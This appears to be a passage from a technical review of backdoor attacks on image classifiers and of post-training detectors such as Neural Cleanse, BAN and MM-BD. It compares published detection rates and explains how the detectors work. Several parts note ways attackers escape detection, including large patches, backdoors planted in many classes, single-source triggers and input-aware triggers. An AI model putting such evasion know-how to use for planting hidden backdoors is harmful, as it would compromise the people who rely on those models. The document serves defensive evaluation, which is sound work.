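Attacks cannot always be run at the same poisoning rate. Abad and colleagues wanted to run Narcissus at the same rates as other attacks, but poisoning an entire class of CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, alters only 1% of the dataset. On ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes, poisoning an entire class did not reach 0.5%, the lowest rate they used for the other attacks.

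### Separating the trigger from the training

Researchers often test a detector on BadNets and then on WaNet to show that it copes with newer attacks. WaNet replaces BadNets' patch with a warp, and its published version also assumes that the attacker runs the training. If a detector misses only WaNet, either difference could be responsible, or both together.

The remedy is to test all four combinations. The detection rates in brackets are invented, to show how to read the result.

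| | Poisoning only | Training control |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | Patch in the training data, ordinary training (90%) | The same patch, attacker's training method (60%) |
| Warp | Warp in the training data, ordinary training (70%) | The same warp, attacker's training method (10%) |

A tester who ran only the top-left and bottom-right cells would see detection fall by 80 percentage points and might attribute the whole drop to the warp. After running all four, the tester can see that changing only the trigger lowers detection by 20 points and changing only the training lowers it by 30. The remaining 30 points are lost only when the attacker changes both. Extending this detector to search for warps might therefore help little, because detection would still drop when the attacker controls training.

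For the comparison to work, the right-hand column has to include something a poisoner can't do, such as changing the loss function, and the tester has to make the same change for both triggers. Noise mode is a poor choice because a poisoner with enough data could imitate it. The ASR and clean accuracy should also be similar in all four cells. Otherwise, a low detection rate might just mean that the network barely learned the backdoor.

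A brief search found no study that ran all four cells, though several ran some of them. Nguyen and Tran kept the warp trigger and compared training with and without noise mode, and Wang, Zhai and Ma made the same kind of comparison with reduced colours. Both found that *Neural Cleanse* detected the unusual trigger after ordinary training but missed it after the attacker's modified training. This is decent evidence that an unusual trigger alone is not enough to escape that detector, but it is thin because Wang, Zhai and Ma compared only one model of each kind and neither paper tried its training method with a patch. Peng and colleagues tested patches and warps in the left-hand column, where the attacker can change only the data.

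*BackdoorBench* has nearly all the attacks the full design needs. Its July 2024 version includes BadNets, WaNet, and two attacks that combine a visible patch with training control, Blind and TrojanNN, but no warping attack that works by poisoning alone. A tester could add one by applying WaNet's warp to a fixed set of training images and training on them normally. Blind and TrojanNN change training differently from WaNet, so a strict comparison would also need a new patch attack that changes training the way WaNet does.

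### What papers on defences test

Few papers on defences test enough attacks to separate these effects. Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers and found that most used one to five attacks. The most common were BadNets and Blend, a blended-trigger attack from 2017. The newest of the five most popular attacks was SIG, a clean-label attack that adds faint stripes to the image. Abad and colleagues date SIG to 2021, but Nguyen and Tran cite it as a 2019 conference paper, so the gap between the popular attacks and the newest ones is even wider than the review suggests.

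The papers' evaluations were narrow in other ways. Over 73% of the defences were tested on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K. Most papers used one to three types of model. Only nine of the 183 papers reported any measure of how well the attack was hidden. These figures cover defences of all kinds at nine leading conferences, so they may not hold exactly for post-training detectors.

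Abad and colleagues recommend testing against varied attacks rather than many similar ones, because attacks that hide in different places can expose different weaknesses. Five patches of different colours would add little. By their account, WaNet is hard to see in the image but leaves a visible trace in the network's internal features, while Adap-Blend is easy to see in the image but hard to detect in the features. A newer attack, Grond, is hard to find in the image, the features and the network's weights. Their own experiments use BadNets, Blend, WaNet, Narcissus and AdvDoor. This set covers visible and subtle triggers as well as correct and incorrect labels, but it does not separate the effect of the trigger from the effect of controlling training.

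### What *BackdoorBench* covers

A benchmark saves testers from rebuilding each attack. *BackdoorBench* has grown considerably since Wu and colleagues released it, and the counts below come from the attack and defence lists in its three papers.

| Version | Attacks | Attacks with training control | Defences | Defences that decide whether a model has a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 8 | 2 | 9 | 1 |
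| January 2024 | 16 | 7 | 27 | 1 |
| July 2024 | 20 | 8 | 32 | 2 |

Wu and colleagues list one of the eight attacks in the July version, Marksman, under both data poisoning and training control. The code also includes more attacks than the main experiments. Their January 2024 paper describes 16 attacks and 27 defences but evaluates 12 of the attacks and 16 of the defences. Both that paper and the July version report 11,492 combinations of attack, defence and settings.

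The last column is the most important one for testing detectors. In 2022 and January 2024, *Neural Cleanse* was the only defence in the benchmark that decided whether a finished model had a backdoor, and the July version added only one more, AVEA. Most of the other defences remove backdoors or look for poisoned images, so we can learn little about post-training detection from the thousands of results. *BackdoorBench* is more useful as a source of attacks and of ready-made backdoored models, which anyone can download from its website.

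Wu and colleagues label BadNets "additive", although its patch replaces the pixels underneath. Between January and July 2024, they also changed the label for SSBA and the input-aware attack from "static" to "dynamic". A tester who needs a particular kind of trigger should therefore check how the attack alters an image instead of relying on these labels.

### Putting a set together

The threat statement should determine which attacks to use. The next table lists what each attack tests and whether a poisoner could use it.

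| Attack | Assumption it tests | Possible by poisoning alone? |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | None, for a patch detector: this is the baseline | Yes |
| Blind or TrojanNN | That a patch is as easy to find when the attacker runs the training | No |
| WaNet's warp without noise mode | That the trigger is a patch or an added pattern | Yes |
| WaNet with noise mode | The same, and that a rough imitation of the trigger works | Only with a large share of the data |
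| Input-aware | That one trigger works on many images | No |
| BppAttack | That the trigger is a patch or an added pattern, and that a rough imitation works | Not with its own training method |
| Label-smoothed | That the trigger makes the model almost certain | Yes, with a substitute model |
| Clean-label | That a backdoor learned from correct labels is as easy to find | Yes |

Suppose a company wants to download a road-sign classifier from a public hub. The uploader controls training and can alter digital images, so WaNet with noise mode, the input-aware attack and BppAttack all fit. The tester should also include a patch attack with training control, to show whether any failures come from the unusual triggers. Testing a clean-label attack would waste computing time, because the uploader doesn't need to hide mislabeled training data from anyone.

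An organisation that checks models it has trained on outside data needs almost the opposite set: BadNets, Blend, a clean-label attack, a label-smoothed attack and a plain warp. It should also include noise mode if its data come from a few large suppliers.

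## Results for detectors built for patches and added patterns

*Neural Cleanse* searches for small patches, but it has also detected backdoors triggered by faint patterns spread over the whole image, and about half of the models with warped-image triggers. Yet in one test it missed most of the road-sign models whose trigger was a plain one-colour patch.

### How *Neural Cleanse* decides

*Neural Cleanse* takes one class at a time and treats it as a possible target class, t. It puts a trial trigger into clean images by patch replacement, and adjusts the mask m and the content u to make this sum as small as possible:

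error on t + λ × size of m

The error is low when the model assigns the altered images to t. The size of m is the sum of its values, so a patch that fully replaces 4 × 4 pixels has size 16. The weight λ sets how strongly the search penalizes a large mask. Wang, Yao and colleagues adjusted λ during the search so that the trigger shrank but still worked on more than 99% of the images. Mask values can be anything between 0 and 1, which lets the search change the mask in small steps.

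The detector runs one search per class. This is manageable for ten classes, but it took 5.2 hours for a face-recognition model with 1,283 classes. Wang, Yao and colleagues cut the time to 1.3 hours by stopping the searches early, then finishing only those for the 100 most suspicious classes and 100 others chosen at random.

This gives one mask size per class, and the detector needs a rule for deciding which sizes are unusually small. *Neural Cleanse* uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the sizes from their median. Suppose the target class of a ten-class model needs a mask of size 12, and the other nine classes need masks of size 47, 48, 49, 50, 52, 53, 55, 58 and 60.

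1. The median of the ten sizes is 51.
2. Their distances from 51, in ascending order, are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 7, 9 and 39. The median distance is 3.5, and this is the MAD.
3. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 gives 5.19. The constant makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution.
4. The target class lies 39 below the median, and 39 ÷ 5.19 is about 7.5.

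The detector flags any class that lies below the median and scores more than 2, so it flags this one easily. If the target class needed a mask of 45 instead, the median and the MAD would stay the same, but the score would be 6 ÷ 5.19, or about 1.2. The detector would then miss the backdoor, even though the target class would still need the smallest mask of the ten. With these nine other classes, the cut-off falls at a mask size of about 40.6. The rule can also produce false positives, because a class in a clean model that happens to need a mask of 40 also scores more than 2.

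In 2019, Wang, Yao and colleagues compared six backdoored models with their clean counterparts. Every backdoored model scored above 3 and every clean one below 2. On handwritten digits, where the trigger was a white square of 16 pixels, the search found a mask of size 12 in the same place. In two face-recognition models with triggers of about 3,500 pixels, the search found much smaller masks, of sizes about 311 and 574, in other parts of the image. The patch that the search finds need not resemble the attacker's trigger, as was also true of the dots it found in some warped-image networks.

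Wang, Yao and colleagues also found two simple ways to defeat the outlier test. On German road signs, the score fell below 2 when the white square was larger than 14 × 14 pixels in a 32 × 32 image, about a fifth of its area. It also fell below 2 when the attacker planted separate backdoors for more than eight of the 43 classes, because small masks were then no longer unusual. The search still recovered those triggers, and only the comparison between classes failed. Neither method requires control of training, but people can notice a large patch more easily.

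### What the other detectors assume

*TABOR* (2019) uses the same search as *Neural Cleanse* but adds penalties for masks that don't look like a real patch. According to Xiang and colleagues, it assumes the trigger is a small, compact pattern that sits in a corner of the image and covers no important feature. *TABOR* reports that *Neural Cleanse* almost completely fails when the trigger's size, shape and location vary, and that its own method typically does much better.

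PT-RED, the MM-BD paper's name for Xiang and colleagues' detector, assumes a small added pattern. For each pair of source and target classes, it starts with an empty pattern and gradually changes it until the model assigns about 80% of the source images to the target class. It then measures the pattern's size, usually as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. It gives smaller patterns higher scores and, for a model with ten classes and therefore 90 pairs, fits a statistical distribution to the 81 lowest scores. It leaves out the nine highest because nine pairs share each target class, and all nine could reflect the backdoor. The detector flags the model if a clean model would have a top score at least as high less than 5% of the time.

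This search tends to miss patches because they are large by its measure of size. In one of Xiang and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, class pairs without a backdoor needed patterns with an average size of 1.24. A white 3 × 3 patch on a mid-grey area changes nine pixels by 0.5 in each of three colour channels, so its size is 0.5 × √27, or about 2.6. Unless the network also responds to a much weaker version of the patch, the search will not find an unusually small pattern for the backdoored pair. Xiang and colleagues found that their pixel search failed on patches, but a variant that searches for a small change inside the network, after the first layer, succeeded.

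*ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) instead sets individual neurons to different levels of activity and records how the network's output changes. It flags any neuron that strongly raises the score of one class whatever the image shows, then tries to reconstruct a trigger that activates that neuron. The method therefore assumes that individual neurons can reveal the backdoor. According to Wang, Xiang and colleagues, the reconstruction step also assumes that the trigger is a patch or a blended pattern. Liu and colleagues reported detection rates above 90% in most cases with only one clean image per class.

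To use META, the detector from *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (2019), the user trains many shadow models as stand-ins for the suspect model, some clean and some with backdoors whose triggers are drawn from a broad range. The user then trains a classifier to distinguish the two groups by their responses to a set of inputs, and this training also optimises the inputs. META does not search for a trigger, but it relies on the attacker's trigger resembling those in the range.

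### Results on classic triggers

Wang, Xiang and colleagues compared all five detectors in the paper on MM-BD, published in 2024. They used five triggers on CIFAR-10:

- A chessboard pattern adds 3/255, or about 0.01, to every other pixel.
- A one-pixel trigger adds 75/255, or about 0.29, to a single pixel.
- A noise patch replaces 3 × 3 pixels with random colours.
- A one-colour patch replaces 3 × 3 pixels with a single colour.
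- A blended patch mixes a 3 × 3 pattern into the image at a ratio of 0.2.

The table gives the results for backdoors that the researchers trained on images from all nine other classes. In the paper, the names of these attacks end in "-M", for multiple source classes, so the noise patch is "BadNet-M" and the one-pixel trigger is "1-pixel-M". A detection counts only if the detector also identifies the right target class.

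| Detector | Clean models passed | Chessboard | One pixel | Noise patch | One-colour patch | Blended patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Neural Cleanse* | 56.7% | 100% | 36.7% | 96.7% | 76.7% | 33.3% |
| *TABOR* | 70.0% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 73.3% | 66.7% | 86.7% |
| ABS | 93.3% | 66.7% | 80.0% | 96.7% | 46.7% | 90.0% |
| META | 73.3% | 60.0% | 6.7% | 83.3% | 30.0% | 86.7% |
| PT-RED | 76.7% | 96.7% | 100% | 13.3% | 23.3% | 63.3% |
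| PT-RED and ABS | 66.7% | 100% | 100% | 96.7% | 56.7% | 96.7% |

Each percentage covers 30 models. The paper's main text gives ten models per attack, but a rate such as 96.7% is impossible with ten. The designers of a competing detector made the comparison, although they chose the threshold that worked best for each rival detector.

The results for PT-RED and *Neural Cleanse* matched the detectors' assumptions most closely. PT-RED caught every model with a single altered pixel but only four of the 30 with a noise patch, while *Neural Cleanse* caught 29 with a noise patch and 11 with a single altered pixel. The main exception is the chessboard, where *Neural Cleanse* caught all 30 models even though the attacker had only added a faint pattern. Xiang and colleagues had found the same in their own tests. META and ABS missed most of the one-colour patches, a type that both should handle.

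*Neural Cleanse* flagged 43.3% of the clean models, more than its 36.7% detection rate on one-pixel models. The two rates are not directly comparable, because a detection counts only if the detector names the right class, while a false alarm can name any class. If false alarms fall evenly across the ten classes, only about 4% of models would be flagged for the right class by chance, so the detector was picking up some trace of the one-pixel trigger. The 36.7% still gives little help to a user deciding whether to reject a model, because the paper does not report how many backdoored models the detector flagged in total, whether or not it named the right class.

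The *TABOR* figures do not support its claim to be much better than *Neural Cleanse*. *TABOR* correctly identified more clean models and caught many more one-pixel and blended triggers, but it did worse on both kinds of patch. Its preference for compact patterns may have helped with the one-pixel triggers, since no trigger can be more compact than a single pixel.

META also needs a lot of computing time and many clean images. Wang, Xiang and colleagues needed 32 hours to prepare it for CIFAR-10, while *Neural Cleanse* took about five minutes per model. They list META as using 10,000 clean images per class, but CIFAR-10 has only 6,000 per class, so the figure is presumably a total. A user with that many images and that much computing time might prefer to train a new classifier.

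### Running two detectors together

PT-RED and ABS miss different triggers, so Wang, Xiang and colleagues tried flagging a model if either detector flagged it. This raised the detection rate to at least 96.7% on four of the five triggers in the table. The rate for the fifth, the one-colour patch, was 56.7%.

Combining ABS and PT-RED also raised the false positive rate. ABS alone passed 93.3% of clean models and PT-RED 76.7%, but the pair passed only 66.7%, because a combination like this produces the false alarms of both detectors. ABS flagged two of the 30 clean models and PT-RED flagged seven, so together they should have flagged at most nine. The combined figure implies ten, perhaps because the researchers ran the detectors again and random starting points changed one result.

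Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how rare backdoors are. Suppose a company checks 1,000 models and ten have backdoors. Even if the pair caught all ten, a false positive rate of 33.3% means it would also flag about 330 clean models. The company would have to reject or investigate about 340 models to avoid the ten with backdoors.

### One source class and other datasets

*Neural Cleanse* searches for a patch that works on images from every other class, so a trigger trained on one source class should escape it. Xiang and colleagues tested this with 25 models per attack. They kept *Neural Cleanse*'s default λ but set its search to find triggers that worked on 80% of the images, instead of more than 99%. It caught 100% of the chessboard backdoors trained on nine source classes but only 16% of those trained on one. PT-RED, which examines each pair of source and target classes separately,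 caught 100% of the nine-source backdoors and 92% of the one-source backdoors.

The later comparison shows a smaller effect. With one source class, the detection rate of *Neural Cleanse* fell from 100% to 66.7% on the chessboard, but only from 96.7% to 93.3% on the noise patch. The detection rate of ABS on the noise patch fell much further, from 96.7% to 46.7%. The uneven results may be due to what Xiang and colleagues call "collateral damage", in which a trigger that the attacker trained on one class often works on several others too. *Neural Cleanse* finds a backdoor more easily when it spreads like this. A tester who wants a truly single-source attack should therefore measure the ASR on every class.

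The results also change with the dataset. On German road signs, *Neural Cleanse* correctly identified only 20% of the backdoors with one-colour patches, compared with 90% of those with the faint chessboard, which is the opposite of what its design would suggest. It had only one clean image per class in this test, but with the same number it found 90% of the one-colour patches on CIFAR-100. The road-sign models also used a different architecture, and the paper does not explain the result. A company checking road-sign classifiers should therefore not rely on rates from CIFAR-10, even for plain patches.

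PT-RED also struggles with many classes, because the number of class pairs grows with the square of the number of classes. The 43 road-sign classes make 1,806 pairs, and the 200 classes of TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, make 39,800. Wang, Xiang and colleagues therefore used a reduced version with one search per target class on the larger datasets. On TinyImageNet, this version passed every clean model but caught none of the ten models with a noise patch.

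### Results on newer triggers

In their 2024 comparison, Xu and colleagues tested *Neural Cleanse* and *TABOR* against newer attacks. For each attack, they trained 20 CIFAR-10 models with each of three common network architectures. The table gives the number of models each detector flagged, in the order ResNet18, VGG16, DenseNet121.

| Attack | *Neural Cleanse* | *TABOR* |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean models) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
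| BadNets | 20, 18, 18 | 20, 16, 20 |
| Blend | 20, 19, 20 | 20, 19, 20 |
| WaNet | 11, 10, 13 | 8, 9, 10 |
| Input-aware | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| BppAttack | 0, 9, 0 | 1, 10, 0 |

On BadNets and Blend together, each detector flagged 115 of 120 models. On the three newer attacks, *Neural Cleanse* flagged 43 of 180 models and *TABOR* flagged 38. *TABOR*'s extra penalties gave it no advantage here either.

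Both detectors missed the input-aware attack every time. *Neural Cleanse* also missed all 20 input-aware models that Xu and colleagues trained on road signs. This is the clearest case of a detector failing when its assumption does not hold, since no single patch in this attack is meant to work on many images.

The evidence on WaNet is less clear. In the attack's original evaluation, *Neural Cleanse* recovered a pattern that looked like one from a clean network, but across 60 models the detector flagged more than half, without flagging any clean models. A few examples of recovered patterns don't reliably show how often a detector will fail.

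The BppAttack results depend heavily on the architecture. On CIFAR-10, *Neural Cleanse* flagged none of the ResNet18 models with BppAttack's reduced-colour triggers, but nearly half of the VGG16 models. The dataset matters too, because *Neural Cleanse* flagged 13 of 20 ResNet18 models trained on road signs. Xu and colleagues do not explain these differences. For a downloaded model, the lowest detection rate is the most relevant, because whoever trains the model can also choose the architecture.

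Xu and colleagues ran all three newer attacks with their designers' default settings. These settings combine an unusual trigger with control of training, so the results do not separate the effects of the two.

### Why the papers disagree about blended triggers

*Neural Cleanse* detected 10 of 30 blended triggers in one comparison and 20 of 20 in the other, although both used CIFAR-10, ResNet18 and a blend ratio of 0.2. The main known difference is the pattern. Wang, Xiang and colleagues blended a 3 × 3 patch into the image. Xu and colleagues blended in random noise and do not state how much of the image it covered, but the original Blend attack from 2017 could cover the whole image.

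The size of the mask does not explain why the small patch was harder to find. A 3 × 3 mask with a value of 0.2 at each pixel has size 9 × 0.2 = 1.8, which is smaller than the mask of an ordinary 3 × 3 patch and should stand out more. Blending over all 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image would give a mask of size 204.8. If Xu and colleagues' noise covered the whole image, *Neural Cleanse* probably detected it by finding a much smaller patch that had the same effect, as it had with the large face-recognition triggers. There may have been no such substitute for the small blended patch, in which case the search had to find nine particular pixels. Neither paper tests this explanation.

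The papers also count successes differently. Wang, Xiang and colleagues require the detector to identify the right target class, while Xu and colleagues count every flagged model. Some of the 20 blended models counted as missed in the first comparison may therefore have been flagged, but for the wrong class.

The two papers also report different results for clean models, which have no target class to identify, so the counting rule can't be the only difference. *Neural Cleanse* flagged 13 of 30 clean models in one comparison and 0 of 20 in the other. Several settings could have contributed. Wang, Xiang and colleagues gave the detector ten clean images per class and adjusted its threshold. Xu and colleagues gave it 1% of the training set, or about 50 images per class, and used the default settings of a different software package. They also poisoned 5% of the training images for the blended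 attack, whereas Wang, Xiang and colleagues poisoned 1,000 images, or about 2%.

To find out which differences matter, a tester could run both blended patterns through the same copy of *Neural Cleanse*, with the same clean images and threshold. For each pattern, the tester should report how many models the detector flagged at all, which is enough for rejecting suspicious downloads, and how many it flagged for the right class, which matters to someone who plans to repair the model.

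## Results for detectors that do not assume a trigger type

*Neural Cleanse* missed every input-aware model because it searched for one patch that works on many images. A detector can avoid this problem by looking for a backdoor's effect on the network instead of its trigger, but it then has to assume what that effect is, and it can be wrong about that too.

FeatureRE (2022) and BTI-DBF (2024) assume that a backdoor uses different parts of the network's internal activity from ordinary image recognition. *UNICORN* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023) adds a very flexible description of the trigger. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) searches through a list of trigger types, so it still assumes that the trigger is one of those types. The table also includes BAN and MM-BD, whose papers supplied many of the results for *Neural Cleanse*.

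| Detector | What it assumes about a backdoored model | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|
| FeatureRE | The trigger's effect inside the network is separate from the effect of ordinary image content | Weights and clean images |
| UNICORN | The same, and the trigger is a fixed pattern in some transformed version of the image | Weights and clean images |
| BTI-DBF | The features behind correct answers are separate from those behind the backdoor | Weights and clean images |
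| BAN | Small changes to the weights send many clean images to the target class | Weights and clean images |
| MM-BD | Some input gives the target class an unusually large lead over every other class | Weights |
| DeBackdoor | The trigger resembles a type on the defender's list | The model's outputs and clean images |

### Separating the backdoor from ordinary features

A network turns an image into internal numbers called features before it computes its logits. If the backdoor has its own features, they should determine the prediction whenever the trigger is present, whatever else the image shows. Wang, Mei and colleagues tested this on a CIFAR-10 model with a patch backdoor. They kept the features most sensitive to the trigger and replaced the others with features from 100 random clean images. The model still predicted the target class 95.32% of the time.

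UNICORN combines this idea with a more general version of the patch formula:

x′ = φ⁻¹((1 − m) × φ(x) + m × t)

The function φ converts the image into another representation, and φ⁻¹ converts it back. The mask m and the pattern t work as they do for a patch, but on the converted image. If φ leaves the image unchanged, this is ordinary patch replacement. If φ converts red, green and blue values into hue, saturation and brightness, setting the saturation to zero everywhere turns every image grey, which no fixed patch of pixels could do.

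The defender doesn't know which representation the attacker used, so UNICORN trains two neural networks to act as φ and φ⁻¹ while it searches for m and t. With so much freedom, the search could fool even a clean model, so Wang, Mei and colleagues limit the mask to 10% of the converted image and require the altered picture to look similar to the original. The change must also work through a small share of the features, even when the remaining features come from a different image. UNICORN flags the model if the resulting trigger sends more than 90% of images to one class.

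In the UNICORN paper's own test on CIFAR-10, UNICORN detected 19 of 20 models with a patch trigger, 20 of 20 with a photo filter and 18 of 20 with WaNet's warp. Neural Cleanse detected 19, 2 and 8, respectively. Each detector wrongly flagged one of 20 clean models. UNICORN therefore worked on more types of trigger without losing accuracy on patches, but it took 2.7 times as long.

BTI-DBF splits the features first and looks for a trigger afterwards. It gives each feature a mask value between 0 and 1 and makes this difference as small as possible:

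error using m × features − error using (1 − m) × features

The difference is small when the features inside the mask give correct answers and those outside give wrong ones. BTI-DBF then trains a generator to alter images so that the features outside the mask change a lot and those inside change little.

Xu and colleagues found that the search in the first step can reach a low value without separating any features. A mask of all ones passes every feature to the first term, so the model's answers stay correct, and passes nothing to the second, so the answers there are poor. They added a penalty on the size of the mask, and this version detected far more of their BadNets, Blend and WaNet models than the original did.

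### Disturbing the weights

BAN uses the same feature mask with the penalty, but it never reconstructs a trigger. It works in four steps:

1. It searches for small changes to the network's weights that cause as many errors as possible on clean images. On CIFAR-10 each weight can change by up to 30%, so a weight of 0.50 can end up anywhere from 0.35 to 0.65.
2. It finds a mask that separates the features behind correct answers from the rest.
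3. It runs clean images through the altered network, using only the features outside the mask.
4. It flags the model if a large share of the images end up in one class.

Altering the weights of a clean network should cause errors spread over many classes, but in a backdoored network it can activate the learned shortcut to the target class without any trigger. When Xu and colleagues applied BAN to two simple four-layer networks, the one with a BadNets backdoor assigned 3,607 of 5,000 clean images to the target class, while the clean one assigned 419. They added the mask because changing the weights alone gave very different results from one run to the next.

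BAN needs no embedding function, but the user has to choose how much to disturb the weights and how strongly to penalise the mask. Too much disturbance destroys the network, so Xu and colleagues lowered the limit from 30% on CIFAR-10 to 10% on larger photographs. A small change in the penalty can also change the mask a lot. In their CIFAR-10 example, the mask kept 96% of the features with a penalty weight of 0.7 and only 7% with 0.8. They used 0.75. A user can choose the penalty by checking the size of the mask, without knowing whether the model has a backdoor, but would probably need to check again for each new dataset.

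### Newer attacks and plain patches

Xu and colleagues ran these detectors on the same CIFAR-10 models as *Neural Cleanse*. The table shows how many of the 20 models per architecture each detector flagged, in the order ResNet18, VGG16, DenseNet121.

| Attack | FeatureRE | UNICORN | Improved BTI-DBF | BAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean models) | 2, 3, 5 | 6, 6, 8 | 0, 6, 3 | 0, 0, 0 |
| BadNets | 14, 13, 19 | 18, 16, 15 | 18, 18, 17 | 20, 19, 20 |
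| Blend | 20, 16, 12 | 19, 18, 18 | 20, 16, 19 | 18, 17, 20 |
| WaNet | 15, 12, 20 | 20, 18, 17 | 18, 16, 14 | 20, 20, 19 |
| Input-aware | 15, 8, 14 | 11, 17, 16 | 20, 20, 14 | 20, 20, 19 |
| BppAttack | 12, 5, 16 | 17, 15, 8 | 20, 14, 16 | 20, 18, 20 |

All four detectors did much better than Neural Cleanse on the three newer attacks. Of 180 models, BAN flagged 176, the improved BTI-DBF 152, UNICORN 139 and FeatureRE 117, compared with 43 for Neural Cleanse. The largest improvement was on the input-aware attack, where BAN flagged 59 of 60 models.

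Some of the other detectors' successes are less impressive because they also flagged clean models. On DenseNet121, UNICORN flagged eight of 20 BppAttack models and eight of 20 clean ones, so this result is not evidence that it detected the backdoor. On VGG16, FeatureRE flagged five BppAttack models and three clean ones.

The detectors that depend on separable features were also worse at finding BadNets, the oldest kind of trigger. *Neural Cleanse* flagged 56 of the 60 BadNets models, while the improved BTI-DBF flagged 53, UNICORN 49 and FeatureRE 46. All three trailed *Neural Cleanse* on ResNet18, but the pattern was less regular on other architectures. FeatureRE flagged one more DenseNet121 model than *Neural Cleanse*, and BTI-DBF matched it on VGG16. A tester who leaves out BadNets because it is old could miss this weakness. Even BAN flagged fewer Blend models than *Neural Cleanse*, 55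 against 59.

Xu and colleagues think a simple patch leaves a weaker mark on the features than newer attacks do. To test this, they measured the classification error on clean images using only the features outside the mask, where the backdoor should be. The error was 0.26 for BadNets and 0.20 for Blend, but 2.34 for WaNet, 2.25 for the input-aware attack and 2.80 for BppAttack. An error of 0.26 means the network still gave the correct class a probability of about 77%, so the mask had not isolated features that lead to the wrong answer.

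The high errors are harder to interpret. A ten-class model that guesses, giving every class a probability of 10%, has an error of 2.30. For WaNet and the input-aware attack, the mask had kept 90% and 96% of the features, leaving the network little to work with, so it may have been close to guessing. Xu and colleagues raise the same objection to a high error they got for BadNets without the penalty. Only BppAttack's error is clearly higher than that of guessing.

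The detectors' settings may explain part of their weakness on BadNets. Xu and colleagues had to adjust both FeatureRE and UNICORN. With default settings, FeatureRE missed even BadNets, and UNICORN flagged every model, including clean ones. UNICORN had caught 19 of 20 patch models in its designers' own test. A detector that depends this much on its settings is risky for a user who has only one suspect model and nothing to tune it on.

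BAN also did well on other datasets. On German road signs it flagged all 80 models with BadNets, WaNet, input-aware or BppAttack backdoors, while the improved BTI-DBF flagged 72. But the road-sign results include no clean models, so they give no false positive rate. On two sets of photographs with 200 classes each, BAN flagged all 40 models with WaNet or input-aware backdoors and none of the 20 clean ones.

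### A second test of UNICORN and BAN

For their 2025 review, Abad and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse, UNICORN and BAN with default settings on MNIST and CIFAR-100, using ten poisoned models for each case. They could not run UNICORN on MNIST because its code does not accept greyscale images. The detectors caught successful BadNets and AdvDoor attacks across architectures but missed successful Narcissus attacks. Detection was slightly better on ResNet18 than on the others.

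AdvDoor adds the same trigger, a universal adversarial perturbation, to every image. Narcissus is a clean-label attack that needs only poisoned data. Its success against BAN is surprising because BAN caught nearly all the models from three attacks designed for an attacker who controls training. BAN had also caught 18 of 20 CIFAR-10 models backdoored with a different clean-label attack, so it does not fail on clean-label attacks in general.

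On MNIST, AdvDoor and Narcissus rarely worked, so a low detection rate in those tests is weak evidence of how well the detectors work. Four of BAN's five authors also helped write the review, so its case study is not an independent check on BAN.

### How MM-BD measures a class's lead

MM-BD looks at the logits instead of the features. The margin of a class is its logit minus the highest logit among the other classes. If a picture of a stop sign gets logits of 4 for "stop", 1 for "speed limit" and 0 for "warning", the margin for "stop" is 3 and the margin for "speed limit" is −3. For each class c, MM-BD looks for the input with the largest possible margin:

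r_c = max over x of [g_c(x) − max over k ≠ c of g_k(x)]

Here g_c(x) is the logit of class c for the input x. The search starts from an image of random pixels and changes them step by step to increase the margin, keeping every value between 0 and 1. Wang, Xiang and colleagues repeat the search from 30 random starting points and keep the largest margin. The detector needs no clean images because the final image doesn't have to resemble a real one.

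A backdoor should produce a large margin because every poisoned image carries the same trigger, while ordinary pictures of a class such as birds differ in species, angle and lighting. The network can therefore learn an excessively strong response to the trigger, which raises the target class's logit and lowers the others. Wang, Xiang and colleagues saw both effects in a model with a one-pixel trigger and the target class "deer". When they searched for an image that maximized the "deer" logit, the other logits were much lower than in the same search on a clean model.

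Maximising the logit alone would cause false alarms. In a clean model trained on TinyImageNet, the image with the highest logit for "plunger" also had a high logit for "drumstick", probably because the objects look alike. Its margin was therefore small. Many classes have a similar class like this, so a class without one would look suspicious. Maximising the margin instead makes the search avoid features that the two classes share.

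### From margins to a decision

MM-BD then has to decide whether the largest margin is unusual. It sets that margin aside, fits a probability distribution to the other K − 1 margins, where K is the number of classes, and calculates:

p = 1 − H0(r)^(K − 1)

H0(r) is the probability, under the fitted distribution, that one class without a backdoor has a margin below r, the largest margin found. Raising it to the power K − 1 gives the probability that K − 1 such classes all have margins below r, so p is the probability that at least one of them reaches r by chance. MM-BD flags the model if p is below 0.05 and names the class with the largest margin as the target.

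The exponent grows with the number of classes because a model with more classes is more likely to produce a large margin by chance. Suppose H0(r) = 0.999. MM-BD flags a model with ten classes, where p = 1 − 0.999⁹, or about 0.009, but not one with 100 classes, where p = 1 − 0.999⁹⁹, or about 0.094.

| Classes | p when H0(r) = 0.999 | H0(r) at which p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.009 | 0.9943 |
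| 43 | 0.041 | 0.9988 |
| 100 | 0.094 | 0.9995 |
| 200 | 0.181 | 0.9997 |

The target class therefore has to stand out more in a model with many classes, but the detector also has more margins from which to estimate what is normal. A ten-class model leaves only nine margins once the largest is excluded. Estimating a probability as extreme as 0.999 from nine numbers depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution. Wang, Xiang and colleagues assume a gamma distribution. If the model is clean, the largest margin is a normal value like the others, so leaving it out makes the estimated distribution too narrow.

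### What the linear-model argument proves

Wang, Xiang and colleagues support MM-BD with a short mathematical argument. They consider a linear model, in which each logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values, and assume that it classifies every training image correctly with a margin of at least τ. The attacker adds a pattern v to an image x from the source class s and labels the result as the target class t. The argument has three steps:

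1. The model gives the triggered image its new label, so g_t(x + v) − g_s(x + v) ≥ τ.
2. It classifies the original image correctly, so g_s(x) − g_t(x) ≥ τ.
3. In a linear model, g(x + v) = g(x) + g(v). Adding the two inequalities cancels everything that depends on x and leaves g_t(v) − g_s(v) ≥ 2τ.

The trigger must overcome the source class's lead of τ and then create a lead of τ for the target class. Wang, Xiang and colleagues conclude that the target class's largest margin is at least 2τ, whereas ordinary training images guarantee only τ for any class.

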